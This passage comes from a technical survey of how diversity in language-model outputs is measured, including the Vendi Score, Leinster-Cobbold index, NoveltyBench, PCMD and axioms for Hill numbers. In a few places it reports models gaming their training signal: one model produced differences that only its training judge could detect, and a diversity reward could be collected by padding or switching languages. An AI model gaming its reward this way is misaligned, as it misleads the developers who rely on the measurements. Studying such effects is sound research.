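This defence of the HHI doesn't apply to indices that measure only balance. A model that gave one answer every time would have a Gini coefficient of 0, the same as a model that spread its outputs evenly over a thousand answers, and its Pielou evenness would be undefined (0/0). An evaluator can avoid both problems by fixing the list of valid categories in advance and including the empty ones. If only one of ten listed categories is used, the Gini coefficient is 0.90. But such a list is seldom available for open-ended requests.

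## The case for indices that weigh similarity

Suppose a model tells ten jokes about why an animal crossed the road, and only the animal changes. If an evaluator sorts them by animal, they fill ten equally common categories and have a Hill number of 10 at every order. If the evaluator sorts them by punchline, they fill one category and have a Hill number of 1. Neither number suits jokes that are almost the same. Concentration and evenness indices share this limitation because they too use only each category's share of the jokes. To give a value in between, an index needs to include how similar the jokes are.

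### Rao's quadratic entropy and mean pairwise distance

The statistician C. R. Rao studied an index that gives the expected distance between two random outputs. If d_ij is the distance between categories i and j, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

Q = sum over all i and j of p_i p_j d_ij

Each term is the chance of drawing category i and then category j, multiplied by the distance between them. Two draws from the same category add nothing because their distance is 0. When all different categories are at distance 1, Q equals the Gini-Simpson index, the chance that two draws differ, and the even set scores 0.90. The ten kinds of flowing water have a similarity of 0.8, so the distance between them is 0.2 and they score only 0.18.

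Mean pairwise distance applies the same idea to the outputs themselves, without categories:

MPD = (sum of d(x_i, x_j) over all pairs with i < j) / (N(N - 1)/2)

Rao's formula also pairs each output with itself, at distance zero, so for N separate outputs Q equals MPD × (N - 1)/N. With 50 outputs, Q is 2% lower than MPD. The average similarities in *Artificial Hivemind* are 1 minus this index. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 21 embedding-based diversity measures. Mean pairwise distance was the most widely used, though several others performed better on the paper's benchmark.

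The index is popular because it is easy to explain and works with any distance. But like the Gini-Simpson index, it barely rises once a set is fairly diverse.

### The Leinster-Cobbold index

Leinster and Cobbold extend the Hill numbers by replacing the share in each category's rarity, 1/p_i, with a similarity-weighted sum. With the similarities in a matrix Z, that sum is

(Zp)_i = sum over j of Z_ij p_j

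This is the average similarity between category i and a random output, and Leinster calls it the category's ordinariness. A thorny bush is ordinary in a region full of thorny bushes, even if its own species is rare there. The index is then a power mean of 1/(Zp)_i over the outputs:

D_q^Z = (sum of p_i × (Zp)_i^(q - 1))^(1/(1 - q))

At order 2 this simplifies to one divided by the average similarity of two random outputs, or 1/(1 - Q), which turns Rao's entropy Q into an effective number. For the flowing water, 1/(1 - 0.18) gives the 1.22 found earlier.

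Including similarity can change which of two communities is more diverse. Leinster uses counts of six butterfly species from the canopy and understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador. If all species are treated as completely different, the effective number of species at order 2 is 3.7 in the canopy and 3.2 in the understorey. But most of the canopy butterflies belong to three species of a single genus. With a similarity of 0.5 between species of the same genus, the effective number falls to 2.4 in the canopy but only to 2.8 in the understorey.

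The index also reduces the sharp rise that splitting a category can cause in a Hill number. In another of Leinster's examples, three species have shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and biologists then reclassify the largest as two equally common species. The Hill number of infinite order doubles from 1.67 to 3.33, although no animal has changed. If the two new species have a similarity of 0.9, the Leinster-Cobbold index rises only to 1.75.

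The evaluator still has to supply a similarity for each pair of categories. Leinster suggests asking how diverse a set would be if it held only those two categories in equal amounts. If the answer is d, the similarity between them is 2/d - 1. An evaluator who thinks that "river" and "stream" together amount to 1.2 metaphors would use a similarity of 0.67.

### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, took a different route to an effective number. Their index needs only the outputs and a similarity function that gives every output a similarity of 1 with itself. The calculation has four steps:

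1. Compute the similarity of every pair of outputs to get an N × N matrix K.
2. Divide every entry by N.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ_1, ..., λ_N of K/N.
4. Take the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues and exponentiate it.

In one line,

VS = exp(-(sum of λ_i ln λ_i))

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. When similarity is the cosine between embeddings, the eigenvalues describe how the embeddings spread over a set of perpendicular directions. If all the embeddings point the same way, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If all N embeddings are at right angles to each other, every eigenvalue is 1/N and the score is N.

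The eigenvalues can be used as shares because they sum to 1, as the diagonal entries of K/N do. They must also not be negative, so the similarity function has to be a positive semidefinite kernel, such as cosine similarity. The same entropy formula is called the von Neumann entropy in quantum mechanics, and "Vendi" is short for "von Neumann diversity".

The Vendi Score equals the Hill number of order 1 when two outputs have a similarity of 1 if they share a category and 0 otherwise. If the outputs are listed by category, K has square blocks of ones along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A block for n_i outputs has one non-zero eigenvalue, n_i, because multiplying the block by a vector of ones gives n_i in every position. Dividing by N gives the share p_i, so the non-zero eigenvalues of K/N are the category shares and the score is exp(H). For the collapsed set, the eigenvalues are 0.91 and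 nine values of 0.01, which give the same score as before, 1.65.

Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, proved this result and used it to extend the score to every order:

VS_q = (sum of λ_i^q)^(1/(1 - q))

As with Hill numbers, low orders give more weight to small eigenvalues, so they are more sensitive to rare kinds of output. High orders depend mainly on the largest cluster. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of image generators' outputs, and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

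The indices give different values even for two hypothetical outputs with a similarity of 0.5. If K is their similarity matrix, K/2 has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25 off it, so its eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25. Their entropy is 0.562, so the Vendi Score is exp(0.562) = 1.75 at order 1. At order 2 it is 1/(0.75^2 + 0.25^2) = 1.60. In the Leinster-Cobbold index, each output has an ordinariness of (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, so the effective number is 1/0.75 = 1.33 at every order.

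Friedman and Dieng think that averaging similarities, as both Rao's entropy and the Leinster-Cobbold index do, loses information about how features combine. They illustrate this with coloured shapes that have a similarity of 1 if they share both shape and colour, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. Consider two sets of four:

- The first has two red circles and two blue squares.
- The second has a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square.

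The average similarity, including each item's similarity to itself, is 0.5 in both sets, so both have a Rao's entropy of 0.5 and a Leinster-Cobbold index of 2. The Vendi Score is 2 for the first set and 2.83 for the second, which has no duplicates. An evaluator looking for repetition would presumably want the second set to score higher.

### Rényi kernel entropy

Jalali, Li and Farnia (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation of Generative Models in Learning Multi-modal Distributions*, wanted to count the modes of an image generator. They proposed a family of entropies computed from the eigenvalues of K/N and concentrated on order 2:

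RKE = -ln(average of k(x, x')^2)

Here x and x' are independent random outputs and k is their similarity. The exponential of this entropy, the "mode count", is one divided by the average squared similarity. On a given sample it equals the Vendi Score of order 2, because the squared eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries. For the two outputs with a similarity of 0.5, the squared similarities are 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, which average 0.625, and 1/0.625 is again 1.60.

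This identity makes order 2 much faster to compute. Squaring and adding the entries takes about N^2 steps, whereas finding all the eigenvalues of an N × N matrix takes about N^3, unless the embeddings have few dimensions. The identity also explains why the Vendi Score of order 2 is higher than the Leinster-Cobbold index of order 2. The Vendi Score is the reciprocal of the average squared similarity, while the Leinster-Cobbold index is the reciprocal of the average similarity, and squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller.

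Jalali and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel as their similarity function:

k(x, y) = exp(-|x - y|^2 / (2σ^2))

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the outputs form clusters, and σ is much larger than the clusters but much smaller than the gaps between them, two outputs have a similarity near 1 when they are in the same cluster and near 0 otherwise. The mode count then approaches 1/(sum of p_i^2), the Hill number of order 2, with clusters as the categories. *Be More Diverse than the Most Diverse* (2024) likewise notes that ordinary Rényi entropy of order 2 is the case where similarity is 1 for identical items and 0 for the rest.

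In a test on artificial clusters, an early adversarial network had a mode count of 1.11, so it effectively produced one cluster, while a later design reached 8.93 on the same data. The mode count is an effective number, not a literal count. Uneven clusters lower it, and if σ is too small, almost every output counts as a separate mode.

### When unrelated texts look alike

All the effective numbers above assume that a similarity of 0 means "nothing in common". Text embeddings rarely give a 0, even for random pairs like those in *Artificial Hivemind*.

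Consider 100 unrelated texts in which every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.3. This is again illustrative arithmetic. The largest eigenvalue of K/100 is (1 + 99 × 0.3)/100 = 0.307, and the other 99 are each (1 - 0.3)/100 = 0.007. The entropy is

-0.307 ln 0.307 - 99 × 0.007 ln 0.007 = 0.363 + 3.439 = 3.801

and the Vendi Score is exp(3.801), or about 45. At order 2 it is 1/(0.307^2 + 99 × 0.007^2) = 1/0.0991, or about 10. So a set of 100 unrelated texts has an effective number of 45 or 10, depending on the order, and the Leinster-Cobbold index gives only 3.3. The same calculation for other levels of background similarity gives:

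| Similarity of every pair | Mean pairwise distance | Leinster-Cobbold | Vendi, order 2 | Vendi, order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.2 | 50 | 85 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 10 | 45 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 7.2 |

The last row is worrying for anyone who tests a model on a single prompt. A hundred answers with a hundred different ideas could plausibly have similarities around 0.7, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' same-prompt comparison. The Vendi Score would then be 7.2, which would look like collapse to a reader who took it as a count of ideas.

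Background similarity doesn't necessarily change which set ranks higher. If different categories have a similarity of 0.3 and outputs within a category are identical, the even set's Vendi Score falls from 10 to 7.7 and the collapsed set's from 1.65 to 1.57. But diverse sets lose more than collapsed ones, so the ratio between two scores no longer has the simple meaning that made effective numbers attractive. An evaluator can compare the score with that of a reference set of different answers to the same prompt, embedded by the same model. The reference set should also be the same size, because the Vendi Score tends to rise with the number of outputs. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) examines this problem.

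### Early results on molecules, images and genomes

The original case for the Vendi Score rested mostly on examples where it detected something that an older measure missed. In one, Friedman and Dieng compared 2,500 molecules from each of several generators. The molecules from a hidden Markov model, one of the simpler generators, were dissimilar on average but included clusters of exact duplicates. Their mean dissimilarity, the older measure, was 0.871, among the highest in the comparison. Their Vendi Score was the lowest, at 250.9, and the next lowest was 475.3.

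The duplicates support the Vendi Score's ranking, but the size of the scores is harder to interpret. A mean dissimilarity of 0.871 converts to a Leinster-Cobbold index of 7.8 at order 2, whereas the Vendi Score for the same molecules and similarities is about 251. Both are effective numbers, but neither is obviously the number of kinds of molecule.

Friedman and Dieng also tested for mode collapse on Stacked MNIST, a standard dataset whose images each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible classes. Two adversarial networks produced all 1,000, so counting classes revealed no collapse. Their Vendi Scores were 746.7 and 866.6, against 943.7 for the original data. Uneven class sizes explained only part of the gap, since the exponential of the entropy over classes was higher, at 921.0 and 948.7. In a simpler check, they drew 500 examples from one to ten known classes. The score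 rose steadily with the number of text genres, but with handwritten digits it rose for the first six classes and then fluctuated.

The tests on photographs used similarities from Inception, a network trained to recognise objects. None of the generators tested matched the diversity of its training data. Of three models that generated pictures of bedrooms, a diffusion model had the best precision and recall, which are standard measures of image quality and coverage, but the lowest Vendi Score (7.97, against 8.48 and 8.76). These generators are several years old, so the results matter mainly as evidence about the index.

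A later simulation, in *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (Nielsen, Pasarkar and colleagues, 2025), resembles mode collapse more closely. In it, one variant spreads through a varied population of 100 artificial virus genomes. Mean pairwise difference was an unreliable warning, sometimes rising and sometimes falling as the variant took over. The Vendi Score of order 1 tended to fall when the variant was closely related to the existing viruses, though not clearly at first. When the variant differed from its ancestor by 20 mutations, only a Vendi Score of very low order fell consistently. Dieng, who co-invented the score, is also an author of this study, and the team chose the scenario to suit the purpose, but there is a simple reason for the average to fail. A new variant that is unlike everything else raises the average distance at first, even while it is replacing a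 diverse population with copies of itself.

### Choosing ImageNet subsets by Vendi Score

Some researchers hoped that the Vendi Score could also identify good training data. Jung and colleagues (2025) found that a version of the score correlated well with a trained model's test accuracy. In *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026) suspected that this work did not cover the full range of scores because it built its datasets indirectly, for example by clustering.

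They tested this on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. A new algorithm, on average about 35,000 times faster than the usual method, let them search directly for subsets with very high Vendi Scores. They also built subsets with very low scores and chose others at random, by clustering, or by other criteria. In the main comparison, every subset held 10% of the images. They trained the same small classifier, ResNet-18, on each subset for 4 million images, counting repeats, and measured its accuracy on 50,000 held-out photographs. They repeated the comparison with subsets that had equal numbers of images from every class, so that neither size nor class balance could explain the results.

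Accuracy rose with the Vendi Score over the moderate range, then fell at higher scores. Another measure, facility location, predicted accuracy much better. For each image in the full collection, it finds the most similar image in the subset, then adds up those similarities, so a subset scores higher when it represents the whole collection well. Both measures used the same embeddings, based on how each image would change the classifier's last layer in training, so the embeddings contained useful information that the Vendi Score didn't capture.

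When Bilmes and colleagues compared subsets containing 5%, 10% and 20% of a dataset, the Vendi Score ranked them almost entirely by size. Yet some of the 5% subsets trained better classifiers than some of the 20% subsets.

This is strong evidence against treating a high Vendi Score as a sign of valuable training data, at least for image classification and at order 1, the only order they used. It is weaker evidence against the score as a measure of diversity. The highest-scoring subsets may have been the most diverse and still been poor training data, perhaps because they favoured odd images over typical ones. That explanation is a guess, but it fits Friedman and Dieng's warning that random noise can score highly. Evaluators should therefore use the index alongside a measure of quality. Developers who train a model to maximise the score face the same problem, because a relationship that holds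 for ordinary scores can reverse once someone optimises for them.

### The choice of embedding and kernel

The main objection to all these indices is that their results depend on the choice of similarity function. Friedman and Dieng acknowledge that an overly sensitive function makes every set look diverse and an insensitive one makes every set look uniform. In their results, the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, have a Vendi Score of 19.50 with Inception embeddings and 3.52 with raw pixels. The choice can also reverse the ranking of models. Among generators trained on CIFAR-10, DenseFlow scores higher than VDVAE with Inception embeddings (13.55 against 12.87) but lower with raw pixels (2.94 against 3.34).

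The kernel matters even when the embeddings stay the same. If a Gaussian kernel replaces the cosine for the 100 texts with a cosine similarity of 0.3, the Vendi Score depends on the kernel's width, σ. When σ is 1, the similarity of each pair is 0.50 and the score is about 20. When σ is 0.5, the similarity is 0.06 and the score is about 92. An evaluator could therefore report almost any level of diversity by adjusting σ.

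Defenders reply that every diversity index involves a choice about similarity. Leinster points out that an ordinary Hill number implicitly gives every pair of different categories a similarity of zero, which is seldom realistic. The choice of categories can matter just as much. When Nielsen and colleagues applied Hill numbers to real coronavirus samples from the United Kingdom, two established systems for naming variants gave different levels of diversity and different trends over time. The Vendi Score doesn't need a naming system, though the team grants that the similarity function has to suit each dataset.

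Choosing a similarity measure can also make the question of how diverse outputs are more precise. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) computes two Vendi Scores for web pages that a model generates, one from a description of each page's structure and one from a screenshot. A model might vary the colours while always using the same layout, and a single score could hide this. Leinster likewise calls it "a feature, not a bug" that different similarity measures can give opposing results.

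The choice of text embedding may matter less for ranking language models or prompting methods than the image results suggest. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compares methods in which several copies of a model discuss ideas, and repeats the comparison with five embedding models. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with those from the main embedding model, and the same method came first every time. However, this result covers only one language model on one benchmark, and embedding models with similar training could miss the same differences. Agreement on rankings also doesn't make scores from different embedding models comparable. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) therefore compares systems only under the same embedding model.

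A second index isn't an independent check if it uses the same similarities as the first. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that its Vendi Score and mean pairwise distance are computed from the same matrix, so they would be expected to agree. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) adds a check that needs no embeddings, by grouping outputs with the same meaning and computing the entropy over the groups. This brings back categories and the problem of where to draw their boundaries, but its errors are less likely to match those of an embedding.

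## The case for counting only distinct, usable outputs

The choice of categories or similarities can change a score so much that some researchers want evaluators to decide which outputs count as different, and which count at all, before computing anything. Ten rewordings of a joke would then count as one joke and a string of random words wouldn't count, though both can raise a plain diversity index. Because noise can raise mean pairwise distance, *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) advises that texts should first meet a basic standard of quality.

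### Grouping interchangeable outputs

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two outputs as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one output. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle", including 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT.

The team labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by hand and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them. Its labels matched the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100. To sort a model's outputs, a program compares each new output with a random member of each existing class. The output joins the first class that matches, or starts a new one if none does. The score is the number of classes among ten outputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.76, GPT-4o 2.88 and the tiny Llama 3.2 1B 6.74, though all three are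 now old.

The classifier's errors affect these scores. Suppose it wrongly separates interchangeable outputs one time in five, with independent errors. Ten interchangeable outputs would then fall into about two classes on average, so a score near 2 is hard to tell from complete repetition. The opposite error would merge outputs that a user would want to see separately.

### Merging and splitting categories

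As with the HHI, moving a boundary matters most when it involves the dominant category. Suppose the 91 outputs in the collapsed set's large category all compare time to a river. An evaluator might merge two of the rare metaphors, merge a rare one, such as a stream, into the river category, or split the river category into 46 outputs about the river's constant flow and 45 about being carried away.

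| Categories | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1.65 | 1.21 |
| Two rare categories merged | 9 | 1.63 | 1.21 |
| A rare category merged with the river | 9 | 1.56 | 1.18 |
| River split in two | 11 | 3.10 | 2.41 |

At order 1, splitting a category with share p into equal halves adds p ln 2 to the entropy, which multiplies the effective number by 2^p. The factor is 1.88 for the river category and 1.007 for a category with 1% of the outputs, so an evaluator with limited time should check the largest category first.

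The definition of a distinct output can also determine whether a method appears to work. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model earns a reward for each answer that a program verifies as correct. One type of problem asks for a short Python function that returns a factor of each of several numbers, and two functions count as different solutions if they return different factors. By this definition, a training method meant to preserve diversity added 0.43 distinct solutions per eight attempts on problems of medium difficulty. When the researchers treated the two members of a factor pair as the same (3 and 6 for the number 18), the gain fell to 0.08. On harder problems, it fell from 0.42 to zero. With a differently worded prompt, however, gains of about half a solution remained under the coarser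 definition.

### Requiring a minimum quality

Zhang and colleagues also have a score that includes quality. They imagine a user who looks at one output after another and asks for the next with probability p, which they set at 0.8. For k outputs the score is

utility = (1 - p)/(1 - p^k) × (sum over i of p^(i - 1) × new_i × u_i)

Here new_i is 1 if output i starts a new class and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, and u_i is a quality rating from 1 to 10. Llama 3.2 1B, which produced the most classes of the 20 models, came 15th on this score. Gemma 2 2B, another small model, came first.

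The score can't show why a model did well or badly. Two excellent but different answers followed by eight repeats score 4.03, and ten different answers of quality 4 score 4.00.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, wanted to know whether preference tuning (RLHF and similar methods) really reduces diversity. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that describe an input but leave the purpose of the program to the model, and had each model write 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs are the same if they return the same outputs on every test. The "effective semantic diversity" of the set is

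(number of distinct valid programs) / (number of all programs)

The team compared Llama models with different training. On the usual embedding index, preference-tuned models scored 1.86 standard deviations below models fine-tuned only on example answers, but on effective semantic diversity they scored 0.77 standard deviations above. The rankings differ partly because the embedding index also counted broken programs.

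The size of the gain is uncertain, though. The team defined a pairwise version of the measure, which counts a valid program and a broken one as different. If half of a model's 32 programs crashed and the rest did the same thing, the model would score 0.52. The comparison appears to use this version, because several models score higher than their share of valid programs, which is impossible for a count of distinct valid programs. Fewer than half of these models' programs were valid, and in that range, repairing broken programs tends to raise the pairwise score even if the repaired programs do nothing new.

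The evidence from creative writing is weaker than the reported effect suggests. Shypula and colleagues used a language model to judge the quality and similarity of stories written for 100 prompts. They report that preference tuning raised effective diversity by 1.54 standard deviations, but in their scores for individual models, preference-tuned models did better in only 10 of 21 matched comparisons. In a typical case, Tülu 3 8B with no examples in the prompt, reinforcement learning cut the plain diversity of the stories from 60 to 25 and raised their quality from 59 to 91, while effective diversity barely changed (19.8 to 19.0). This still supports counting only usable stories, since the plain index alone would suggest a severe loss, and some of the lost variety was in stories that few readers would want.

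Someone also has to choose the threshold. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a training method that sets one for each prompt, based on the quality scores of five answers from the original model. An answer above the threshold earns a diversity reward equal to its distance from the most similar other answer, and an answer below it earns none. Without the threshold, a model can collect the reward by switching languages or adding padding. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. But if the quality scores favor conventional answers, the threshold will exclude unusual ones that a user might have valued.

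### Labelling the approach behind a solution

Two correct answers can still express the same idea in different words. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats two correct solutions to a math problem as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently, or see it from a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. A red-teamer could similarly label attacks by strategy.

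To test the definition, 17 annotators compared 80 pairs of correct solutions, with two people judging each pair. They agreed on 80% of pairs overall, but on only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. A language model, GPT-5.2, then judged the pairs and matched the final human labels on 85% of them. It disagreed with only 2 of the 64 labels that both annotators had agreed on.

The team used this judge to test five older measures, including embedding distance, overlap of word sequences and the share of distinct equations. Each test compared two sets of four solutions, one with one more approach than the other. The measures usually ranked the sets correctly when one had a single approach and the other had two, but they did much worse with two and three approaches, or three and four. Correct solutions to a problem share much of their text whatever the approach, because they restate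 the same conditions and format the answer in the same way. Small changes in wording or notation were also enough to make solutions with the same approach score as less similar than solutions with different approaches.

Counting only distinct, usable outputs matters when developers train for diversity. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-3B from 15% to 28%, but reduced the expected number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions from 2.30 to 1.79. A method that also rewarded differences in wording left the model with only 1.52 approaches, even though its textual diversity rose during most of training. About 81% of that rise came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach.

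Using several approaches also has practical value. Lee and colleagues instructed the same model to follow particular approaches and took a majority vote over 16 solutions. Accuracy was 58.1% when all the solutions used one approach and 64.9% when they covered four.

The counts still depend on the judge. Under early versions of the instructions, it split solutions over trivial differences, so the team instructed it in the final version to merge them when in doubt. When the team repeated the analysis with Claude Sonnet 5 as judge, every trained model again used fewer approaches than the original, so the decline is fairly secure. But the ranking of the trained models changed with the judge. A method that rewards distinct equations had the most approaches of the four according to GPT-5.2 (1.88) and the fewest according to Claude (1.71).

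A judge that works for measurement can also fail as a training target. The team rewarded a model for producing approaches that a third judge, from the Qwen family, classified as different. The number of different approaches fell by 18% by that judge's count, but by 38% by the count of GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. The counts diverged because the model had learned to produce differences that only the Qwen judge detected.

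### When better quality hides a collapse

The main objection to counting usable outputs is that the count combines how often a model succeeds with how varied its successes are, so a model can score higher by succeeding more often even if its successes become less varied. This happened with the programming tasks. The preference-tuned models scored higher overall because they produced more valid programs, but when Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, these models were less diverse than the others by 1.31 standard deviations.

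The formula for the expected number of distinct correct solutions shows how this can happen. If a model is correct with probability P, and a fraction q_c of its correct answers use solution c, then K attempts produce on average

sum over c of (1 - (1 - P q_c)^K)

distinct correct solutions. Suppose model A is correct 10% of the time and spreads its correct answers evenly over five solutions. Model B is always correct but gives one solution 90% of the time and a second one 10% of the time. In eight attempts, A produces 0.75 distinct correct solutions on average and B produces 1.57. B wins on the count, although its correct answers are far more concentrated.

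Defenders of the count can reply that B is more useful to someone who will see eight answers, because that person will rarely encounter A's variety. That is a good reason to use the count when choosing a model for a fixed number of attempts, but the count doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether training has narrowed what the model can do.

For that purpose, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* proposes measuring diversity among correct answers only:

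PCMD = 1 - (sum over c of q_c^2)

Pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD) is the Gini-Simpson index with wrong answers left out. The matching effective number of solutions is 1/(1 - PCMD). Model A has a PCMD of 0.80, or 5 effective solutions, and model B has 0.18, or 1.22.

The researchers applied it to a synthetic benchmark with five types of problem, including graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles and meal planning. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it uses, so the benchmark needs no judge or embedding. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on each type with three versions of reinforcement learning, and PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 factor problems in more than one way. Training reduced that number to as few as 22, depending on the method.

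Their explanation is that every correct solution earns the same reward, so the model gets the most practice at whichever solution it already produces most often. Rare solutions appear less and less until the model has almost no chance to relearn them. Higher accuracy doesn't require this loss. When the researchers stored one example of each correct solution and had a smaller model practise them equally, its chance of solving a problem within eight attempts was 90% higher than with one of the ordinary methods, and its effective number of solutions was 1.9 times as high.

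Seven large models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, produced only 1.17 to 1.47 effective solutions. More attempts helped little on some problems. GPT-5.6 Sol answered each factor problem 512 times and found, on average, between one and four of the several hundred solutions.

PCMD doesn't account for how often a model fails, and it is undefined for problems with fewer than two correct answers. On the first three difficulty levels, the large models answered 99.1% of questions correctly and had an average PCMD of 0.232. The most diverse of the small models reached 0.570 but answered only 27.3% of its questions correctly. Evaluators who report PCMD therefore need to report the success rate too.

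## Which axioms should a diversity index satisfy?

Another way to choose an index is to agree first on axioms that any diversity index should satisfy, then find which formulas satisfy them all. Mathematicians and economists have done this for indices based on category shares, and more recently computer scientists have done it for indices based on distances between outputs. Each list of axioms seems reasonable by itself, but the lists conflict on how to treat repetition, which matters a great deal when checking for mode collapse.

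### Axioms for shares

The least controversial axioms are symmetry and indifference to empty categories. Symmetry means that the order of the categories doesn't affect the score. Indifference to empty categories means that adding a category with no outputs doesn't affect it either. If a model never compares time to a thief, adding "thief" to the list of metaphors shouldn't change the model's score.

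Evenness indices such as Pielou evenness and the Gini coefficient either depend on empty categories or change abruptly when a category disappears. Suppose outputs fall into three categories, two with equal shares and a third whose share shrinks towards zero. Pielou evenness approaches ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63, then jumps to 1 if the evaluator drops the third category once it is empty. The Gini coefficient approaches 0.33, then falls to 0 when the category is dropped.

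Under the transfer principle, moving outputs from a common category to a rarer one should raise diversity, as long as the rarer category doesn't end up larger than the common one. *Diversity in Choice as Majorization* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2024) calls this a "Robin Hood transfer" and uses it to compare the student bodies that a school could admit. In the collapsed set, moving one output from the largest category to one of the others leaves them with 90 and 2 outputs and raises the effective number at order 2 from 1.21 to 1.23. It takes 81 such transfers to turn the collapsed set into the even set.

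One set majorizes another of the same size if, when each set's category sizes are listed from largest to smallest, the first set's running total is never below the second's. Some series of transfers (and relabellings) can then turn the first set into the second. An index is Schur-concave if such transfers never lower it, and strictly Schur-concave if they always raise it. Shannon entropy and the Gini-Simpson index are strictly Schur-concave. Richness is Schur-concave but not strictly, because transfers between categories that already contain outputs don't change it.

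Many pairs of sets can't be compared in this way. If six outputs fall into three categories as 4, 1 and 1, the running totals are 4, 5 and 6. If they fall as 3, 3 and 0, the totals are 3, 6 and 6. Neither set majorizes the other, and their ranking depends on the order of the Hill number. The 4-1-1 set has the higher effective number at order 1 (2.38 against 2), the two sets tie at order 2, and the 3-3-0 set has the higher number at infinite order (2 against 1.5). The choice of order can change the ranking only for pairs of sets that the transfer principle doesn't rank.

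The principle also treats equal shares as the ideal, but people sometimes want a different mix. A school, for example, might prefer to match the population of its district. Echenique and colleagues allow for this by shifting each category's count by the gap between an equal share and the target share before they test for majorization. With three types of student and equal shares as the target, a class of 3, 2 and 1 is more diverse than a class of 1, 4 and 1. If the target is 1, 3 and 2, the ranking reverses. An evaluator who wants a model's answers to match the distribution of human answers would need a similar adjustment.

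The replication principle is the axiom behind the oil-company example. If n equally large sets have the same shares but no categories in common, pooling them should multiply the diversity of a single set by n. When two such collapsed sets are pooled, the effective number at order 1 doubles from 1.65 to 3.30. Entropy rises from 0.50 to 1.19 and the Gini-Simpson index from 0.17 to 0.59, so neither satisfies the principle, because neither exactly doubles.

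### Leinster's characterisation of the Hill numbers

Leinster proves that the Hill numbers are the only indices with six properties:

- The index is symmetric.
- It ignores empty categories.
- Small changes in the shares cause only small changes in the index, as long as no category appears or disappears.
- A set with only one category scores 1.
- The index satisfies the replication principle.
- Suppose the outputs fall into groups that have no categories in common. If someone replaces one group with another of the same size that scores at least as high, and it still shares nothing with the other groups, the score of the whole set doesn't fall.

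Any index with all six properties is the Hill number of some order q, which may be negative or infinite. A seventh requirement, that a set with two categories never scores more than 2, excludes the negative orders.

The proof first shows that n equal categories must score n, which follows from replication and the score of 1 for a single category. The property about groups implies that the score of the whole set depends only on the sizes and scores of the groups. Leinster then shows that the groups' scores must combine through a power mean, whose exponent determines q.

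The continuity condition is deliberately weak because a stricter one would exclude richness, the most widely used index, which drops by a whole unit when a category's share goes from 0.01% to zero. The transfer principle isn't on the list. Adding its strict form would exclude richness and the largest-share index, leaving only the orders above zero and below infinity.

The theorem needs the property about groups, because the reciprocal of the Rosenbluth/Hall-Tideman index, R × (1 - G), has the other five properties but isn't a Hill number. It gives a score of 2 both to a group with two equal categories and to a group with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pooling the first group with an equally large group of two other equal categories gives a score of 4, but pooling the second group with that same group gives only 3.8. This violates the property, since the first and second groups have the same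 score. Someone who never needs to combine groups could accept this and keep the index, so the theorem doesn't force everyone to use Hill numbers.

It also doesn't say which order to use, and it applies only to indices of shares, which ignore how similar the categories are.

### Diversity within and between groups

Evaluators often have outputs in groups, such as attacks of several broad types. When the groups have no categories in common, a Hill number splits into two factors:

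D_q(whole set) = D_q(group sizes) × (average D_q within groups)

The first factor is the effective number of groups. The average is a power mean with exponent 1 - q, in which a group with share w_i of the outputs has the weight

w_i^q / (sum over j of w_j^q)

These weights follow from a theorem that Leinster adapts from work by Routledge in 1979. The theorem assumes that diversity splits into a factor between groups and a power mean within them, and that the index is symmetric, is continuous and gives n equal categories a score of n.

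Suppose 80% of the attacks in a red-team set are role-play, split evenly between two kinds, and 20% hide the request in a code, split evenly among eight kinds.

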